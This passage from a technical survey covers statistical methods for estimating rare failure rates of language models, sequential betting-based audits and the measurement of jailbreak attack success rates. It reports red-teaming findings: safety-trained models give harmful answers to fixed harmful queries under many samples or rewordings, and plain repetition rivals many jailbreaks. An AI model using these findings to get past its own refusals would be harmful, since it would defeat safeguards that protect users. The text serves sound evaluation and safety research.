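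The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a curve that turned zeros into small positive numbers. They fitted the curve to the true rates of other tokens. An evaluator testing a real system doesn't know any true rates in this range, so she couldn't fit such a curve to correct an estimate of zero.

More computing power won't always help search methods. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, even though the hash's probability can be calculated by treating the output as random. Extrapolation could in principle handle such cases, but their version treats the two parts of an activation as independent, which they are not. With many more samples, its error levelled off and stayed above that of the search methods.

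### Harmful answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues held each input fixed and studied how the output varied by chance. A chatbot that samples its words may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. They gave 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak wording, to five open-weight models with safety training. A judge model scored the answers.

Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries when it gave one "greedy" answer to each, choosing the most likely token at each step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each query, 74.0% of the queries drew at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Ranking models from small samples can also give the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after 1,000 answers per query.

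Angell and colleagues then estimated each query's failure rate with the altered models and importance weights described earlier, using a tenth of the queries to choose how strongly to alter the models. With 1,000 samples per query, most estimates were close to the rates measured from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that their method matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around one in 10,000. The method also did at least as well as random sampling on leading questions that can prompt a model to flatter the user or invent facts.

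The accuracy comparison excludes every query for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure. Based on the reported shares, this removes about 26% of the queries for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The method's accuracy is therefore untested on the safest queries, where random sampling is least useful.

The exclusion also distorts the comparison near the limit. A query with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one failure in 10,000 answers. If it does, its brute-force rate will be at least one in 10,000, ten or more times the true rate, and an accurate estimate will look too low.

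Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, without trying to trick the model being tested. The estimated failure rates often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For one query to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst paraphrase. The first figure is too small to check by brute force and may be far too low, as reweighted estimates often are.

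Fresh samples support the general finding. For 100 of the queries, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each wording. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimates. Choosing the worst of 25 paraphrases exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but the result shows that the failure rate for one wording is a poor guide to the failure rate for the same request worded differently.

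### Forecasting the worst unseen query

Users will send queries that nobody tested, and the riskiest of these may matter more than the average. Let *F*(τ) be the share of queries whose failure rate is at most τ. The chance that at least one of *n* independent new queries has a higher rate is 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*. For example, if one query in 1,000 has a failure rate above τ, the chance that 5,000 new queries include at least one such query is 99.3%.

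*F* is hard to estimate near the top, where a test set contains few queries or none. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, offers a way to extrapolate. If the maximum of many independent draws, after rescaling, approaches a stable distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. A forecaster can fit one of these families to the highest failure rates in a test set and project how the maximum will grow with more queries.

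Jones and colleagues took this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team found that measuring each query's failure rate by sampling took too much computation. The team instead used the probability that the model would give a specific harmful answer written in advance. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates would be a better input, because a model can fail in many ways besides giving that one answer.

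Their own, simpler forecast puts the observed shares from the test queries directly into the formula, without using the three families. They split their 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. Forecasts from the first group closely matched the results in the second. This was an easy test, because almost every original query had paraphrases in both groups.

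The simple forecast also can't predict a risk higher than any in the evaluation set. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds τ, it gives a zero chance that any later query will. But the exact 95% upper bound on the share of queries above τ would be 0.13%, and at that share, 5,400 new queries would almost certainly include one. A fitted extreme-value distribution can extrapolate to higher risks if the pattern among the highest observed rates continues beyond them.

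### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to Wu and Hilton's models and tokens with a method that doesn't have to find a triggering input. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of common ones and multiplies their probabilities. Their version works on activations instead of text:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the activations, and fit a distribution with heavy tails to them.
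2. Take 2,000 activations and score each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its closest rival. The event occurs when the score reaches zero.
3. Set a bar that the top 40% clear, and multiply the running estimate by 0.4.
4. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors. Move every activation by many small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the bar.
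5. Repeat with a higher bar until the bar reaches zero.

An event with a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4 to the power 23 is just under 10⁻⁹.

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the loss, so that they could score zeros without the fitted curve. For a true rate *p* and an estimate *q*, theirs is

loss = ∫ (*t* − *p*)/(*t* + ε)^α d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *q*

They weight each token's loss so that the same relative error counts about equally however rare the token is. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low incurs about the same loss as one ten times too high. When α is 2, the underestimate incurs nearly five times as much loss as the overestimate. Setting α to 2 and ε to zero gives Wu and Hilton's loss. The rule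 is "proper", meaning that forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting their honest best estimate.

| Method | Average loss at α = 1.5, for one, two and four layers | Average loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |
| Recombined activations | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Search, separate positions | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
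| Search, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

When zeros count as zeros, the search methods drop from first place to last. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code for the method that recombines activations, which improved that method's results. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it ranks first when underestimates are penalized heavily. Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough might prefer overestimates, but any particular estimate from this method could still be too low.

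Multilevel splitting's lead at α = 1.5 is less certain than it appears in the table. At a rate of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, so the ground truth has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest hits, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination.

Splitting's accuracy also depends on the fitted distribution. In Parulekar and Liu's test on 12 hexadecimal tokens, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for 8% of the tokens with their standard distribution and for 92% with a normal distribution, which has thinner tails. The method may also reach activations that no text could produce, and it takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as recombination.

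### Weighted ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the text of an answer as the model writes it. Physicists developed weighted ensemble sampling to simulate rare molecular events. The original model writes every token, and the evaluator chooses only which partial answers to continue.

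Suppose the model starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After a few tokens, the evaluator pauses and sorts them into two groups, 10 that look likely to turn harmful and 990 that look ordinary. She draws 500 answers from each group, with replacement, and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Each answer drawn from the first group now has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.002%, and each one from the second has 0.99/500, or 0.198%. The model continues all 1,000, and she repeats the process at later checkpoints. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

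Each group keeps its total weight, and answers within a group are drawn in proportion to their existing weights. Sorting the answers badly therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Liu and colleagues tried sorting unfinished answers by the judge's score, but that score is often uninformative early on. Their hybrid version sorts by the model's internal activations at first and switches to the judge's score later.

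They tested it on toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters, using 14,336 samples per run. They compared it with Angell and colleagues' method and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which steers partial answers using learned predictions of how they will end. For one prompt, the best hybrid version's average estimate was within 1% of the brute-force rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, while the average from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 35%. But that rate comes from about 13 failures in just over a million samples. Its exact 95% interval runs from roughly half the stated rate to 1.7 times it, which includes both averages.

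The spread between runs is more informative. The most precise hybrid version shown was about 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while sorting by the judge's score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient. By the same calculation, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' method were also less efficient than random sampling here, at about 0.5 and 0.6 times. Liu and colleagues picked the versions in this comparison from a larger set, which may make those versions look better than they are.

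Their test on harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B was fairer in that respect, because they used a sorting rule that had already worked well on the stories. With 1,024 samples, the hybrid version was closer to the brute-force rate than both rivals in all three categories of the main comparison. For disinformation, which had a 2.6% failure rate, its estimates varied by 0.52 percentage points between runs, no better than the standard error of 0.50 points for 1,024 random answers. For illegal goods, which had a 0.25% failure rate, the spread was 0.07 points, against 0.16 for random sampling. These figures come from five runs each, but they suggest that the method improves on random sampling only when failures are fairly rare.

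Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the run. For another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and rescored their existing samples. The weighted ensemble estimates stayed within 14% of the new rate, while estimates from both competing methods were about 60% too low. A proposal distribution built to find one kind of failure rarely samples the others. Evaluators must still choose the new definition without looking at the outputs.

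### Comparing the methods

The best-checked results at very low rates come from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They criticise earlier tests for relying on too few occurrences found by brute-force sampling. They built more than 300 events with independently estimated rates, some as low as one in a billion. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model retrained to make the event more common. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and they adjust the penalty's strength during training according to how uneven the importance weights become. The training needs no examples of the event, so they don't have to find a failure first.

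This estimator was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting training, for events in which certain tokens appear at rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of runs typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That accuracy is enough to tell a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to certify that a rate is below a limit only a few times higher than the estimate.

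| Method | What is random | Access needed | Lowest rate checked | Models | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and reweight (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Weights | 10⁻⁹ | One to four layers | Often zero for the rarest events |
| Recombined activations (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Weights | 10⁻⁹ | One to four layers | Too high, most of all for the rarest events |
| Altered model (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs | Weights | About 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 14 billion parameters | None on average, but can read low in most runs |
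| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | Weights | 10⁻⁹ | One to four layers | Depends on the fitted distribution; sometimes far too low |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Outputs | Activations, or only the judge's score in a weaker version | About 10⁻⁵ for stories, 0.25% for harmful queries in the main comparison | 33 million to 8 billion parameters | None on average; zero if no sampled answer fails |
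| Retrained model (Yang and colleagues) | Outputs | Weights | 10⁻⁹ | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | None on average, but can read low if the copy misses some failures |

All of these tests evaluate single estimates. A safety claim needs an upper bound that holds 95% of the time, and none of the tests checks one.

The tests also vary either the input or the output while holding the other fixed, whereas both vary randomly in a deployed chatbot. Angell and colleagues propose combining their method with a model of what users send, but they haven't tested this.

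These papers also do not test long agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools. Importance weights multiply token by token, so they can become extreme over such long outputs. If the proposal's probabilities differ from the original's by 1% in the same direction at every token, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids this problem, but each time an evaluator copied a partial run, she would also have to copy the agent's whole working environment, including its files and any open connections.

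Closed models are harder to test because most of these methods need the weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only prompts and answers. They convert a random vector into a prompt using the vocabulary of a separate open model, score the answer, and apply multilevel splitting to the vectors. With as few as 200 evaluations per estimate, they tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the two closed models, they measured only how often an answer was extremely long. They warn that their rates apply to these artificial prompts and are useful for comparing models, not for predicting how often users will see the behaviour.

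## Letting the auditor choose freely: tests based on betting

A test based on betting lets an auditor follow hunches, which a preregistered plan does not, and it doesn't require knowing how likely she was to pick each case, as importance sampling does. She starts with a stake of 1 and bets, case by case, that a stated claim about the system is false, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable to her if the claim were true. There is a known limit on how likely her stake is to grow large by luck if the claim is true, so a large stake is evidence against the claim. She can choose what to test next for any reason and stop whenever she likes. However, the method restricts the kind of claim she can test and how she draws each case.

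### A worked bet

The chatbot from the earlier example fails on 30% of requests in a rare dialect, group G, which makes up 2% of traffic. Suppose its developer claims that the chatbot passes at least 90% of the time in every group with at least 1% of traffic. An auditor suspects that it passes only 70% of the time in some group, and bets on that figure. In each round, she names a group, then draws a case from it at random and scores the result.

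Each result multiplies her stake by the probability of that result if she is right, divided by its probability if the group passes exactly 90% of the time. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 = 7/9. She rejects the claim if the stake reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate of 5%.

Four failures in ten cases give 3⁴ × (7/9)⁶, or 17.9, which is not quite enough. In an ordinary test, running an eleventh case because the first ten came close would be optional stopping, but here she can run it. If it fails, the stake rises to 53.8 and she rejects the claim. If it passes, the stake falls to 13.9 and she can carry on or give up.

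For a group with failure rate *f*, the expected factor is 3*f* + (7/9)(1 − *f*), which simplifies to 7/9 + (20/9)*f*. This is exactly 1 at a failure rate of 10% and 0.89 at 5%. If the developer's claim is true, no group she is allowed to choose has a failure rate above 10%, so she can't expect to gain, whichever group she chooses next and whatever her reasons. If the claim is false and she bets on G, the expected factor is 1.44, and her stake reaches 20 after about 20 to 27 cases on average.

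The auditor still has to name the group before she sees the result. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, states that in adaptive sampling generally, the choice may depend on everything observed so far but not on the outcome it is about to produce.

### Why the guarantee survives any stopping rule

The stake is an example of an e-process, whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if the hypothesis under test is true. A stopping time is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only the results so far. The formal definition in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) also requires the process to start at 1 and never fall below zero. Any process that meets these two conditions is an e-process if its expected next value never exceeds its current value, as with the auditor's stake under the developer's claim.

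Ville's inequality turns the definition into a false-alarm rate. If the hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the claim is true and the auditor stops as soon as her stake reaches 20. Her average stake when she stops is at most 1. If she reached 20 in more than one audit in twenty, those audits alone would push the average above 1, and the others couldn't offset them because a stake is never negative. Under any other stopping rule, she can end with 20 or more only in audits where her stake reached that level, so no rule produces more false alarms than this one. Betting systems that seem to beat a fair casino game, such as doubling the bet after every loss, depend on unlimited credit, which the auditor doesn't have.

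The auditor needs a bet more for the freedom to choose when to stop than for the freedom to choose groups. Suppose she had fixed the number of cases at ten and switched between groups as she pleased. Under the developer's claim, each case would still have at most a 10% chance of failing, so the chance of four or more failures would be at most 1.3%. The ordinary exact test would therefore reject the claim after ten cases, when the stake has reached only 17.9. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows that 1 divided by the stake works as a p-value that stays valid under constant checking, so the two tests can be compared directly. After ten cases it is 0.056, compared with 0.013 for the ordinary test. The bet's p-value is higher because it has to remain valid if she goes on to run an eleventh case.

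The auditor must still fix the claim, the rejection level and her rule for setting the odds before the bets they apply to. She also can't reset her stake to 1 after a losing run, because each restart adds its own chance of a false alarm, as each extra test does in ordinary testing. If she wants several attempts, she can divide her original stake among them. Hait similarly warns that confidence sequences, the interval version of these tests, don't remove the bias from an unrestricted search before the sequential analysis, so a heavily tuned evaluation still needs held-out cases or a plan.

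### Two hypotheses and four ways to bet

Zhou and colleagues built an auditing framework on this principle. They test two hypotheses side by side. The hypothesis about the model has the same form as the developer's claim: every group with at least a minimum share of inputs has an average score at or above a threshold. If the auditor rejects this hypothesis, the system has a failure mode.

The auditor's hypothesis is that her search will succeed, meaning that from case *m* at the latest, it will choose only groups that score below the threshold. If the results reject this hypothesis, the system has passed this particular audit. The auditor's hypothesis and the hypothesis that the system has no failing group can't both be true, so she can test both at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. Both are false if the system has a failing group but the search doesn't settle on failing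 groups.

Zhou and colleagues give four statistics for testing the model's hypothesis. The statistics differ in how the auditor sets the odds and when she starts betting.

| Statistic | Pass rate she bets on | When the betting starts |
|---|---|---|
| LR (likelihood ratio) | One fixed figure, such as 70% | At the first case |
| LR-UI (with universal inference) | An estimate from the results so far | At the first case |
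| SR-LR (with the Shiryaev–Roberts method) | One fixed figure | She divides the stake among many possible starting points |
| SR-LR-UI | An estimate from the results so far | She divides the stake among many possible starting points |

Betting on a fixed pass rate can miss real failures. Suppose the auditor bets on 70% and a group actually passes 85% of the time. The developer's claim is false, and each bet multiplies her stake by 1.11 on average, but her stake will usually shrink over an audit because the average gain comes from rare audits with many failures. With these odds, the stake tends to grow only when the failure rate is above 18.6%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) makes the general point that a valid e-process can have no power. Betting on an estimate reduces this problem because the odds move towards the failure rate she is finding.

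Dividing the stake helps an auditor who needs time to learn where to look. Suppose her first 20 cases all pass before she discovers the dialect. A single stake would have shrunk to 0.0066, and she would need about 52 cases from G to raise it to 20. If she had divided the stake equally among 50 possible starting points, most of it would be unspent or only slightly reduced, and she would need about 35 cases from G.

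### When a system passes

No test of the auditor's hypothesis is useful before case *m*. Suppose two auditors make identical choices up to that point, then one settles on a failing group and the other never does. Their results before case *m* follow the same distribution, so any early test that often gives the second auditor a pass gives the first a pass just as often, and for the first a pass is a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before case *m*, no valid test can give a pass with probability higher than its false-alarm rate.

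From case *m* on, the auditor runs a second stake in the opposite direction. With a threshold of 90%, she might bet that the groups she is choosing pass 95% of the time. Each pass then multiplies this stake by 1.056 and each failure halves it. The stake reaches 20 after 56 passes in a row, and each failure adds about 13 to the number of passes needed. Passing a system can therefore take much longer than catching a failing one. When the stake reaches 20, the rejection establishes only that at least one of the groups she chose from case *m* on met the threshold, not that all of them did.

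Passing shows that the system is robust everywhere only if the search is what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotically consistent. Whenever a failing group exists, such a search ends up on groups below the threshold as the number of cases grows. They list several strategies that qualify, including random sampling combined with a standard prediction model, and algorithms for finding the best of many options by trial and error. They prove that, for these strategies, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as *m* goes to infinity, so rejecting one means accepting the other.

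Real audits have a finite *m*, and the theorem doesn't specify how large it must be. In their main experiments, *m* was 40. If an auditor of the chatbot draws her first 40 cases from random traffic, she has a 45% chance of seeing no request in the dialect and a 79% chance of seeing no failure in it. She may therefore know nothing about G when the second stake begins, even if her strategy is consistent in the limit.

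### Tests on science questions and clinical notes

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Zhou and colleagues did not test a real model on its 448 questions. They assigned each combination of subject and level a probability of a correct answer and simulated the scores. The threshold was 85% and the minimum share was 5%. Biology and physics always met the threshold, while accuracy in chemistry varied:

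| Setting | Simulated accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large failure | 25% to 40% |
| Medium failure | 50% to 75% |
| Small failure | 60% to 77% |
| No failure | 92% to 96% |

Each setting had 100 simulated audits of up to 250 questions each. The adaptive auditor was a program that retrained small neural networks after every answer to predict which questions the system would get wrong. It did not know the subject labels. SR-LR-UI detected failures most often of the four statistics. Adaptive auditors did much better than two auditors with fixed strategies. One sampled evenly across the known groups, and the other learned where to look from 30 extra questions and then stopped learning. The fixed auditors often passed systems that had a failing group. An auditor that knew the failing group from the start could finish in 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a failure when there was none.

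Chemistry accounted for 187 of the 448 questions, or 42%, so the failing group was more than eight times the minimum size and easy to find. The experiment provides little evidence about how well this auditor would find a group with 5% of the questions, let alone 2%.

The second experiment was an audit of a real language-model system that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as unstable housing or drug use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts in 88% of comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories fell below the threshold of 83%. Over 40 repeated audits of up to 400 comparisons each, SR-LR-UI again detected the failure most often and needed the fewest annotations, apart from an auditor given the weak categories in advance. The program tended to sample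 less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

A single category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, below the 5% minimum, so a failing group has to include more than one category. The two worst categories together make up 7.1% of the comparisons and have 63% agreement. Because this system had failing groups, the experiment could measure how often the tests detect a failure, but not how often they raise false alarms.

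### Drawing at random within a group

The guarantee holds only if the auditor draws each case at random from a group of at least the minimum size, so it doesn't cover prompts she writes herself. Suppose a system always fails on 0.1% of inputs and never on the rest. The worst possible group with a 1% share contains all of those inputs and fails 10% of the time, so the developer's claim is true. An auditor who knows which inputs fail can type three of them, grow her stake from 1 to 27, and reject the true claim. This happens because her odds were fair only for cases with at most a 10% chance of failing, and the prompts she chose were certain to fail.

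Those three prompts still prove that the system can fail. To use them in a bet, she can describe the kind of request they belong to, classify a sample of real traffic to check that such requests are common enough, and draw new cases at random from those requests. Zhou and colleagues discuss having a person or a language model generate the cases for a system with no traffic yet. They advise describing the result as a finding about the generator's distribution, because a failing group may be rarer in real use than among the generated cases.

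Their GPQA experiment doesn't test this condition. According to its detailed set-up, the adaptive auditor usually picked the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy instead of drawing at random from a group. In the setting with no failure, every kind of question met the threshold, so picking single questions couldn't cause excess false alarms. A more demanding test would use a system with many small groups of questions it fails on, but no failing group of the minimum size.

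The definition of a group is also a problem, because Zhou and colleagues allow any set of inputs with a large enough share, including sets that nobody could describe. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, the inputs on which it fails form such a set. In the clinical notes, the system disagreed with the experts in 12% of the recorded comparisons, above the 5% minimum. Those comparisons form a group with no correct answers, so the overall agreement rate was enough to refute the model's hypothesis before the audit began. The claim is more interesting if it covers only groups that someone can identify before scoring, for example by the category or wording of a note. The test remains valid for this narrower claim as long as the auditor bets only on such groups.

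### What a weak auditor and a passed audit can support

An auditor who never thinks of the dialect will pass the chatbot. If she draws from all traffic, the system passes 99% of her cases, and her second stake typically reaches 20 about 64 cases after the budget runs out. The test result is correct, because her search did fail to find a failing group, but it would be a mistake to report the system as robust. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work. Kaur similarly concludes that the value of a red-teaming procedure as evidence depends on how well it distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, not on how often its attacks succeed.

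Neither outcome gives the auditor an average failure rate. If she rejects the developer's claim, some group with at least 1% of traffic fails more than 10% of the time, so the overall rate is above 0.1%. For the chatbot, that lower limit is a tenth of the true rate. If she does not reject the claim, she has no upper limit on the average.

### Confidence sequences and their price

An evaluator who wants to estimate the failure rate can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each case, built so that in at least 95% of evaluations every interval contains the true rate. To build one, the evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not yet reached 20.

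These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, by an amount that depends on how she bets. Suppose 300 random cases contain no failure. The ordinary 95% upper bound is 1.0%. If she spread each stake evenly over all possible failure rates, the bound from the confidence sequence is 2.9%. If she put half of each stake on a failure rate of zero and spread the rest evenly, the bound is 1.2%. The developer in the first section, who wanted to show a rate below 1% and kept extending his run after failures, could use this second bet. He would need 367 cases without a failure instead of 299, but he could extend the run as often as he liked. At the first failure, he would lose the half of the stake on zero and need many more cases to get the bound below 1%.

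Published comparisons vary just as much. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of software that controls AI agents, reports an upper bound of 6.6% on one error rate with a fixed sample size and 19.2% with a confidence sequence on the same data. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which ranks models on leaderboards, found a much smaller difference. After 2,000 simulated test items, a method that allowed constant checking established 12.79 of 13 true differences between models on average, compared with 12.98 for methods that allowed only one check. On real leaderboards, the gap reached eight percentage points a quarter of the way through a benchmark and had mostly closed by halfway.

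*Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) explains part of why confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. An ordinary interval applies its whole 5% allowance for error to one sample size, while a confidence sequence spreads it over infinitely many, including sizes too large for any budget. The paper proposes an alternative that is valid only between a starting size and a chosen multiple of it, and is narrower within that range. It relies on a large-sample approximation, so it is a poor choice when a test contains few or no failures.

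### Average rates when the sampling adapts

If the evaluator chooses cases adaptively but wants an average over a stated distribution, she again has to correct for how she chose them. She can do this by combining betting with importance weights. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use this approach to estimate a new model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They use older models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, and draw each question with a known probability above zero. The intervals remain valid even if the predictions are poor, though they become wider.

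Very uneven sampling forces the evaluator to make smaller bets. When she draws a question that had a tiny probability, its result gets a huge weight, so she has to keep every bet small enough that no single result could push the stake below zero. In one of their two methods, the largest permitted bet in one direction against an accuracy of 90% is 0.53 if she samples all questions equally. If one question has a tenth of that equal probability, the limit falls to 0.09. In simulations with 500 questions, this method did much worse with sampling designed to make the stake grow fast than with uniform sampling, even when the program was given the model's true probability of answering each question correctly. No sampling rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was often competitive.

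Known probabilities can also determine which cases people score. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which several language-model judges score every case and people check only some. The method starts with a constant rate of human checks, then adjusts the rate based on earlier results, and its confidence sequence stays valid.

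Hait analyses an approach that needs no sampling probabilities. The evaluator divides the inputs into groups with known shares, samples at random within each, and moves between groups as she likes. She keeps a confidence sequence for each group and combines the groups' limits in the same way as the exact bounds in the section on importance sampling. For the searcher's original 100 chatbot cases, the half-and-half bet gives an upper bound of about 20% on the overall failure rate, compared with about 17% from the exact bounds. The bound is about three percentage points higher, but he can stop and choose groups freely without recording any probabilities.

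This is practical with only two groups, but the number of cases needed grows quickly as groups are added. In Hait's idealised case with equal groups, it grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. He also replayed published results for two language models on 57 exam subjects, where one led the other by about ten percentage points. Sampling subjects in their target proportions and keeping one confidence sequence established which model was better after a median of 305 paired tests. With 57 separate sequences, the best sampling rule needed 30,385 tests when every subject counted equally.

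He then compared several guarantees for the same two models, using three ways of weighting the subjects.

| What the evaluator can state | Median number of paired tests |
|---|---|
| One model leads under one stated weighting | 185 to 205 |
| It leads under all three weightings and any blend of them | 285 |
| An interval for its lead under each of the three weightings | 445 |
| An interval for every subject, combined into an overall result | About 24,000 to 30,000 |

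Hait checked the results in the last row after every 100 tests and the others after every ten, but this explains little of the gap. He stresses that the last method is deliberately conservative if only the overall result matters. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark developed a less wasteful method in 2024 that tests the overall average directly by multiplying the groups' stakes together, but Hait did not include it in the comparison. The figures for 57 subjects therefore include the extra tests needed to report on each subject and change the weights afterwards. An evaluator who needs only one average can avoid most of these extra tests by fixing the weights first and sampling in those proportions, but must then give up the search.

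## Measuring the search procedure together with the model

An evaluator can keep the search and instead report how often a stated searcher with a stated budget makes the system fail. The estimand then includes the searcher, the budget and the rule for counting a success, because an attacker who knows which dialect the chatbot handles poorly, for example, succeeds far more often than one who doesn't.

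Red-teamers usually summarise such results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or attack goals that a scorer counts as successful. People compare these rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons are unsound because the rates estimate different quantities.

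### When two attack success rates are comparable

An attack goal is something the attacker wants from the model, such as a guide to building a phishing site. Most published rates count the goals that an attacker met, so they depend heavily on how many attempts each goal got. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that restates the argument, two rates can be compared only if they use the same concept of harm, the same population of goals and the same rule for combining attempts. The scorer must also make each kind of error equally often for both rates.

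Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. Huang's team reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival. The rival method spent 500 steps optimising an attack on each request and then drew one response. Huang's method drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one to be judged. If each try has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response, the chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. We therefore can't tell from the gap in success rates which attack is better. A fairer test would count the rival as successful if it drew a harmful response at any of 392 of its 500 steps.

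Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often an attacker succeeds just by repeating a request. They sent each of 160 requests from another team's comparison of 17 jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer what it should refuse), unaltered, 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With a setting that makes responses more random, 83% of the requests drew at least one response that the scorer counted as harmful. The other team had reported 31% for a single unaltered attempt and 88% for its best jailbreak, which also had about 50 attempts. The two teams used different scorers, so their results are only roughly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. Anyone who presents a new attack should first show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

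Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Answering harmless requests worsens a model's score without making the model less safe.

Scoring errors can create a difference between two equally safe models. If the true success rate is *r*, the rate an evaluator should expect to measure is

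measured rate = *r* × (share of real successes the scorer catches) + (1 − *r*) × (share of failed attacks it wrongly flags)

In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the scorer labels 80% of the outputs from each correctly. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the scorer catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which changing the scorer reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based scorer, an attack's measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as scorer, the rates were 64% and 36%, respectively.

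### How repeated attempts add up

If each independent attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An evaluator with many goals can't put the average *p* into this formula, because goals differ in difficulty. The table shows three systems against which single attempts succeed 10% of the time on average.

| How difficulty varies between goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
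|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 10% chance per attempt | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Chances vary widely, and many are close to zero | 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% |
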